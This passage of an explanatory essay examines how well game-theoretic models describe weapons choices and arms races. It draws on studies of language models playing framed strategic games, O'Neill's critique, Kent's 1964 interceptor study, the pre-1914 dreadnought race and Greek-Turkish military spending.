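On average, the models made the choice that maximised the two sides' total payoff 61% of the time. The figure was 77% in Chicken, 57% in the Stag Hunt and 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Individual models differed widely. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. All 15 models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

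The researchers then added the numerical payoffs to the stories, which made the models choose the equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, and the choice that was best for both sides together 10.6 points less often. Most of the change came from a few models, and several hardly changed their choices. When the researchers removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time.

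Every version was meant to rank the outcomes in the same order, so a player who cared only about that ranking should have made the same choice each time. The stories may have led the models to give weight to things that the payoffs left out, such as harm to civilians. Or the models may have treated a bare table as a mathematics exercise, in which the equilibrium is the expected answer. In either case, the payoffs do not fully explain the models' choices. A senator might also answer differently when shown a table of numbers than when told about a negotiation, and a survey that used only one format would not detect the difference.

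Small details of a story can also change the game. In the autonomous weapons story, the limits are "verifiable", yet the minister fears that the rival will "quietly accelerate". If inspectors could verify the limits, the rival could not cheat for long without being caught, and the minister could respond. The game would then be closer to a repeated one, in which restraint can be an equilibrium.

A description of a situation may not even be enough to tell which game it is. In a study by Cobben and colleagues, GPT-5.1 classified 604 of the 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks as involving several parties with strategic choices. It matched each of these with three of the six games on average, partly because the researchers had told it to include every plausible match. The autonomous weapons negotiation could likewise be a Stag Hunt if the minister thought the diplomatic damage from being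 the only one to deploy such weapons outweighed the military edge.

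## Whether states choose weapons as the models assume

A matrix with accurate payoffs can still mislead if governments do not choose weapons the way it describes. In the simplest models, each state has a single decision-maker who chooses once, from a short list, without seeing the rival's choice.

The physicist P.M.S. Blackett, who organised British operational research in the Second World War, wrote in 1961 that the influence of game theory had been "almost wholly detrimental". According to O'Neill, he argued that investors and card players would have adopted the theory if it had any practical use, and that since they had not, it was clearly useless for the far more complicated problems of war. Serious poker players have since adopted it, so his evidence no longer holds. But poker, unlike a choice of weapons, has fixed rules, a known deck and payoffs in money.

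O'Neill considers it questionable in many contexts to assume that each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. He says that even the historical cases Snyder and Diesing set out as matrices are easier to follow if one side moves after the other. The assumption does fit some military decisions. O'Neill cites a 1955 account of British convoys in Malaya, which insurgents could either storm or snipe at. Each day, the officer in charge hid a piece of grass in one hand and a comrade picked a hand, which decided the convoy's formation. Both sides had a few options, chose again every day and could not see the other's choice. In contrast, a government ordering a fleet makes a decision that lasts for decades, and its rival can often watch the ships being built.

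### Rivals at home

Gray (1974), in *The Urge to Compete*, warned against explaining arms races by a single cause, because different parties on each side race for different reasons. He suggested that for the agencies of the US Department of Defense, the real contest was with the other armed services and the government's budget office, and the Soviet Union served mainly to justify it. He quoted the scientist Jerome Wiesner, who wrote in 1961 that each superpower was "running an arms race with itself".

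A contest of this kind can change the result of a game. In the invented matrix of submarines and frigates, Row could guarantee an average share of 50 by randomising. If Row's admirals all made their careers in frigates and always get the ships they want, Column can build bombers and reduce Row's share to 30. The payoffs to the two states have not changed, but the admirals are pursuing a different goal.

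A modeller can include groups within a state as players. O'Neill describes a game by Brito and Intriligator with six players, the government, electorate and military-industrial complex of each superpower. The two complexes cannot negotiate with each other, but each knows how to act in ways that help both. Such a game addresses the complaint that the models treat a state as one person, but the modeller needs payoffs for six players instead of two.

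Gray was also cautious about explanations based on domestic politics. He thought they might exaggerate how freely officials could pursue their own interests, and he pointed out that outsiders could study the bureaucracy in Washington much more easily than bureaucracies in other capitals. Vested interests exist everywhere, but some systems of government give them better access to decisions. Evidence about American contractors and admirals may therefore be a poor guide to how a rival state chooses its weapons.

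### When a state can attack

Fearon objects that the models leave out what weapons are for. He thinks a model of an arms race should let states decide repeatedly whether to build, accumulate weapons, and attack each other in any period. In 2011, he knew of no model with all three features. In Richardson's early equations, states react to each other automatically. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, states make choices but never accumulate weapons or go to war.

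Adding the option to attack can reverse a prediction. In Fearon's model, two equal states may fight at the outset because the build-up needed for a stable peace would cost too much. Suppose each state has resources worth 1 per period, a round of building costs 0.3, and the next period counts for 0.9 as much as the present one. A war is an even gamble that gives the winner 1.8 in every later period and the loser nothing. If neither state builds and they fight at once, each can expect

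1 + 0.9 × ½ × 1.8/(1 − 0.9) = 9.1.

If a stable peace takes three rounds of building, arming is worth 10 − 0.3(1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 9.19, so the states arm. If it takes four rounds, arming is worth only about 8.97, and each state would rather attack immediately. A model without the option to attack would predict a longer arms race in the second case, when the danger is immediate war.

### Game theory and nuclear strategy

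O'Neill calls it a myth that governments chose their nuclear weapons with the help of game theory, though many writers have assumed they did. The historian Lawrence Freedman wrote that until the mid-1960s, no serious strategist could do without game-theory matrices. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz suggested that game theory became the "operational codebook" of the Kennedy administration.

He looked for studies that stated their assumptions precisely and derived each side's best strategy, and found almost none in the classic literature on nuclear strategy. The exceptions were a 1958 model of deterrence by Morton Kaplan and some simple matrices in Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Citations that supposedly showed game theory's influence usually led him to something else, such as war gaming, submarine search or comparisons between diplomacy and poker. The peace activist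 Anatol Rapoport first defined the Chicken matrix in 1965, although Freedman presents it as a tool of the early strategists. Two other scholars retold Snyder's analysis of deterrence without its assumed probabilities of a Soviet attack, which made an ordinary decision problem look like an early game-theoretic model.

O'Neill also cites a 1971 survey of 177 nuclear strategists outside government, which found only two mathematicians among them. He reports that Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American research centre, estimated in 1965 that its reports might fill twenty feet of shelf, but that the pages discussing game theory could be counted on one hand.

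There is strong evidence that strategists did not calculate their conclusions from games. The evidence against a looser kind of influence is weaker, because such influence would not appear as equations in their work. Rapoport argued that the mere existence of a mathematical theory of conflict encouraged people to think they could solve nuclear dilemmas by pure reasoning, and O'Neill's count of models cannot rule this out.

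It is also unclear from the history whether the models describe governments well. A state can behave as a game predicts even if nobody in it knows the theory, just as the officers in Malaya randomised without solving a payoff matrix.

### Interceptors and warheads

O'Neill regards a secret 1964 study by Glenn Kent, a US Air Force general, as the most solid use of game theory in policy. The study examined how to limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack. One option was a vast system of interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles, and Kent's group used a game devised by Prim and Read to estimate how well it would work.

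In this game, the defender first divides its interceptors among the cities and decides how many to fire at each incoming warhead. The attacker, knowing the whole plan, then chooses its targets. Each interceptor has a certain chance of stopping a warhead, and a warhead that gets through destroys its target. The defender's plan in effect determines how many warheads the attacker needs to destroy each city.

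A simplified example shows why this favours the attacker. Suppose interceptors never miss, and each of ten equally valuable cities has four interceptors. Destroying a city then takes five warheads, so an attacker with 24 warheads can destroy four cities. If the attacker adds five warheads, the defender has to add an interceptor at every city to keep the loss to four, because the attacker can choose where to strike. The defender therefore needs ten interceptors to offset five warheads, or two for each. If the defender wants to lose no more than one city, it needs five extra interceptors for each extra warhead.

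*Damage Limiting*, a declassified paper from January 1964, applied the method to real costs. It came from the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering, for whom Kent worked. The paper put the cost of an interceptor at $1.25 million, its chance of success at 80%, and the cost of each city's radar and related equipment at $400 million. A reliable Soviet missile cost $25 million. Offsetting one more of these missiles with defences around the targets would cost the United States $80 million if it wanted half its industry to survive, and $500 million if it wanted 80% to survive.

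The United States could also try to destroy Soviet missiles before launch. The table shows how many dollars the United States had to spend to offset each extra dollar of Soviet spending. The last two columns assume that the United States had already paid to offset missiles it could not target, such as those on submarines.

| US industry surviving | Defences around targets only | With strikes on launch sites, three Soviet missiles per site | With strikes on launch sites, one Soviet missile per site |
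|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| **60%** | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| **70%** | 10.4 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

If the Soviet Union grouped its missiles in threes, the defender could counter each new missile for slightly less than it cost the attacker, but countering it would cost more than adding it if the missiles were spread out. The finding that adding missiles is cheaper than defending against them therefore depends on the rival responding sensibly.

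The result also depended on the exchange rate between the rouble and the dollar. Kent (2008) recalls in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, that the final study, published in September 1964, put the ratio of American to Soviet costs at 0.8 if 70% of Americans were to survive, which meant the United States could afford the race. His group then realised that the official exchange rate made Soviet missiles look too expensive. With Soviet costs set close to American ones, the ratio was about 2 to 1 for 70% survival and probably 6 to 1 for 90%.

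Kent's group showed the revised figures to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. According to Kent, McNamara said that the United States would probably not win this race and should seek a treaty limiting nationwide defences. He also foresaw the political difficulty of a programme that, even if it succeeded, would still leave about 60 million Americans dead. In January 1967, President Johnson proposed talks to the Soviet premier, and in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, from which the United States decided to withdraw in 2001. O'Neill says that the study strengthened the case for a ban. But the treaty came eight years after the study, and many other arguments were made in between, so we cannot tell whether there would have been a treaty without the study.

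In this game, unlike the simplest weapons models, the attacker sees the defender's firing plan. O'Neill considers this the game's most questionable assumption. The assumption may have made the defence look worse than it was, since being able to hide its plan never hurts a defender in a constant-sum game. But if the attacker did not know the plan, the defender might have to randomise, and the analysts of the time were not used to mixed strategies.

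The attacker might also have chosen its targets badly. *Damage Limiting* calculated that if the Soviet Union attacked the most valuable targets first, ignoring their defences, a $15.1 billion programme could save up to 28 percentage points more of American industry.

### Analysts and their services

Kent's study supports Gray as well as the modellers, because the armed services tried to influence its numbers. The Air Force's representative wanted two American warheads for every Soviet missile silo and claimed that each had a 90% chance of destroying its target. As Kent points out, such a high probability undermined the case for the second warhead. If each warhead works with probability x, the second adds x(1 − x) to the chance of destroying the silo, which is 0.09 when x is 0.9. The study's own figure of 0.6 gave 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. The representative complained that Kent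 was betraying the Air Force. General Curtis LeMay, its chief of staff, opened a meeting by saying he meant to demote Kent, but let him keep his rank after Kent explained the arithmetic.

A few years later, Kent was on the other side of such a dispute. Air Force planners had assigned 200 warheads, five for each of 40 sites, to a suspected Soviet missile defence near Tallinn in Estonia. Civilian analysts called this ridiculous, and the new chief of staff asked Kent to find serious flaws in their report. Intelligence estimates of the interceptors' effectiveness ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent assumed 80%, on the principle that a planner should prepare for the worst case. His method gives the following numbers of warheads, out of 1,000, that would get past the defence to other targets:

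| | Interceptors 80% effective | Interceptors 20% effective |
|---|---|---|
| **One warhead per site** | 602 | 938 |
| **Five warheads per site** | 694 | 800 |

Assigning five warheads per site gives the better worst case, and a player in a constant-sum game with a saddle point should choose on that basis. But the interceptors' effectiveness was already fixed, so the Soviet Union could not choose it in response to the American plan. A planner who wanted to get the most warheads through on average should have assigned five per site only if the 80% figure was more than 60% likely to be right. Preparing for the worst case also justified the service's existing plan. Analysts who use game-theoretic reasoning may still be using it to support a conclusion their employer has already reached.

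### Buying some of each

Kent's group divided its budget among five kinds of forces and defences rather than picking a single weapon from a list. To save 70% of the population, it recommended spending $5.2 billion on civil defence, $12.8 billion on missile defence, about $6 billion on offensive missiles, $3 billion on bomber defence and $1 billion on anti-submarine forces. The first billion spent on each saved more people than the next, so the group balanced the amounts so that one more dollar would save as many people in any of the five.

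Some of these weapons were also worth little alone. *Damage Limiting* considered a combined attack by bombers and missiles. If a city had defences against only one of them, the other would destroy it.

A government choosing between crewed and uncrewed aircraft can also buy some of each. In an invented example, it has $13 billion to spend, and it gets 30√x points for spending x billion on crewed aircraft and 20√y points for spending y billion on uncrewed ones. It gets about 108 points if it buys only crewed aircraft, about 72 if it buys only uncrewed ones, and 130 if it spends $9 billion on crewed aircraft and $4 billion on uncrewed ones. A matrix with one row for each type would leave out this mix, which is the best choice.

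Suppose the rival now builds jammers that halve the value of the uncrewed aircraft. The best plan still includes some, but spending on them falls from $4 billion to $1.3 billion. A state that can adjust its purchases in this way may have no reason to randomise. If each state gains less from each extra dollar it shifts towards either type, whatever the rival buys, an equilibrium always exists in which neither state randomises. The assumption that a state must choose one type or the other is more realistic when it can afford to develop only one new design.

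### The dreadnought race

In Hone's battleship game, each navy chooses what type of ship to build. Before 1914, however, Britain and Germany were both building dreadnoughts, which were large battleships with many heavy guns. The most heated argument was about how many Germany would have and how soon.

Britain usually knew a good deal about Germany's shipbuilding plans in advance, because the German navy normally built its ships to a timetable set out in published laws. Germany could likewise follow British plans, because the British government had to ask Parliament for the money. But Germany might hide a departure from its timetable. According to Seligmann (2010), in *Intelligence information and the 1909 naval scare*, the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, received intelligence that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of schedule. According to these reports, materials for ships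 due to be started in April 1909 were already being assembled in November 1908.

By early 1909, the reports had caused a political crisis in Britain. The opposition demanded eight new dreadnoughts with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", while the cabinet was divided over whether the reports were true and how to respond. Britain had learned of the alleged secret before the ships were officially due to be started. A model in which Germany chooses first and Britain receives an imperfect report fits these events better than one in which each state chooses without any information about the other's choice.

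In such a model, Britain could reasonably order extra ships without being sure that the reports were true. Suppose, for illustration, that ordering the ships would lower Britain's payoff by 1 point and falling behind Germany would lower it by 5. Ordering them would then be worthwhile if Britain had more than a 20% chance of falling behind without them.

Many historians have instead regarded the scare as a panic invented to force the government to order more ships. If they are right, the crisis had more to do with Gray's rivals at home than with Germany. Seligmann shows that the Admiralty did have the information. In *The Height of the German Challenge* (Seligmann, 2024), he adds that Captain Herbert Heath, the new British naval attaché in Berlin, reported extensively on the early orders. This rules out a panic based on made-up information, but admirals who wanted more ships could still have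 exploited genuine intelligence.

British naval policy also had a rule that did not require estimating German intentions. Under the two-power standard, which Parliament adopted in the Naval Defence Act of 1889, the British navy was to be as strong as the next two largest navies combined. If either of those navies added a battleship, Britain would have to add one too. The rule explains why British building might follow foreign building even in peacetime. But it does not specify which ships to build, and as Gray notes of such standards, people can count unlike forces in ways that suit their argument. The rule's existence also does not show how closely Britain followed it. To test the rule over the period from 1860 to 1913, we would need to separate its effect from those of changes in British wealth, technology and domestic politics, which also affected fleet size.

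Intentions played some part. Gray writes that in the early 1900s, Britain accepted that Germany had no immediate plans for war, but saw a German bid for naval supremacy as a sign of wider ambitions that could become a threat. Prestige mattered too, and it was hard to tell a fleet built for prestige from one built to fight. In *The Race with No Finish Line*, Skold (2023) argues that the rivals in such a contest have different goals, since one wants to keep its dominant position and the other wants to take it. A matrix that gives both states the same ranking of outcomes would miss this difference.

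Britain won the battleship race, but war broke out anyway. Samuel Huntington's well-known list of arms races nevertheless recorded this one as ending without war, because he dated its end to 1912. Gray notes that John Mueller criticised this, and that there was a good case for extending the race to 1914. The same race can therefore support either side in the debate over whether arms races lead to war, depending only on the end date chosen.

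A treaty can also change the list of weapons states choose from. After the great naval powers limited their battleships in 1922, they competed in cruisers, destroyers and submarines instead. Within two years, according to a study that Gray cites, all the signatories were building cruisers of the largest size the treaty allowed. A model that included only battleships would have shown the competition ending with the treaty.

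### Greece and Turkey

Many explanations can be made to fit a single arms race, so some researchers have tested arms-race models on long series of spending data. *The Prisoners' Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* (Smith, Sola and Spagnolo, 2000) treats the rivalry between Greece and Turkey as a repeated game in which each country chooses high or low military spending every year. It uses spending as a share of national output from 1958 to 1997 to estimate each country's typical high and low levels and the probability that it will move from one to the other.

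The low level was about 4.4% for Greece and 3.9% for Turkey, and the high level was about 6.5% and 5.3%. The years divided clearly:

| | Greece | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| **1958–60** | Low | Low |
| **1961–67** | Low | High |
| **1968–73** | Low | Low |
| **1974–83** | High | High |
| **1984–88** | High | Low |
| **1989–97** | Low | Low |

Smith and colleagues first tested whether each country switched between spending levels independently of its rival. The test statistic was about 9.1, well below the 15.5 needed to reject independence. They then tested whether either country played tit-for-tat, choosing each year what its rival had chosen the year before, and rejected this for both countries. Each country tended to stay at the same level from one year to the next. Greece had a 95% chance of staying at the low level and Turkey a 93% chance, so the chance of both staying low was about 88%.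 Smith and colleagues concluded that political and bureaucratic inertia explained spending better than reactions to the rival.

The result counts against a race in which each side copies the other, but the evidence for independence is weak. Greece changed level only twice in 40 years and Turkey four times, so the test could have missed even a fairly strong reaction. Both countries moved from low to high in 1974, when Turkey invaded Cyprus. If they switched independently, the chance of both moving up together was about 0.35% in any one year that began with both at the low level, and around 6% over all such years. One such event is not enough to overturn the result, but a crisis can make two rivals arm together without either waiting a year to copy the other.

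Independence does not rule out every game either. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, each state builds regardless of what its rival does, so it would not react to its rival's past choices. But that game fits Greece and Turkey badly, because both spent at the low level in 18 of the 40 years. The test also does not cover the choice between weapons, because a country can replace all its ships with aircraft without changing the share of output it spends on weapons.

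Other methods have given mixed results. In *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005) found a long-run link between the two countries' spending, but not the kind that Richardson's model predicts. They add that attempts to estimate that model have generally failed. India and Pakistan are an exception, as Smith and colleagues report that researchers have found it fairly easy to estimate stable reactions to each other's spending. Some states may therefore respond to their rivals while others hardly do, so a modeller has to check which is true of the pair under study.

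### When a simple model is enough

Modellers reply that a model is meant to leave things out. O'Neill writes that no military model can include enough factors to be precisely true, so analysts look for principles that also hold in situations similar to the one they have solved. One such principle, from the Prim-Read game, is that a defender should never arrange its interceptors so that the attacker strikes a defended target and leaves an undefended one alone.

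This reply is convincing when the conclusion still holds after the missing factors are put back. The ten-city example assumed that interceptors never missed and that all the cities were equally valuable. *Damage Limiting* dropped both assumptions and still found that protecting more of the country made each additional enemy missile more expensive to offset. The cost rose because the attacker was free to choose its targets, but the exact cost varied greatly with the Soviet deployment and the price of a missile. Kent's group accordingly said that its study was meant to give insight into the options, not to predict precisely how an attack would end.

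The reply fails when the missing factor would change the answer. The solution to the arms-market game is a coin toss because neither state can see the other's choice. If a satellite or a naval attaché is likely to discover the choice, the solution changes, so a modeller cannot leave out that possibility. A modeller also cannot ignore a navy that will order frigates whatever the solution is.

Adding factors until the model fits does not solve the problem either. O'Neill built a game in which two superpowers buy weapons that both know to be militarily useless, because each is unsure whether the other knows that it knows they are useless. The game shows that such purchases could be rational. But a modeller who is free to choose what each side believes about the other's beliefs can make almost any purchase look rational, so we would need separate evidence of what the leaders believed before accepting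 the explanation.

A simple model can also be useful when it turns out to be wrong. O'Neill gives the example of an auction in which both the winner and the loser must pay their bids. In theory, one player should make a single bid, based on how much money each player has, and the other should give up. In experiments, people keep raising their bids. Researchers can compare this behaviour with the theory's standard of rational behaviour to see what they still need to explain. Similarly, tit-for-tat made a definite prediction about Greek and Turkish spending in the following year, and its failure was a reason to look for causes inside each country.
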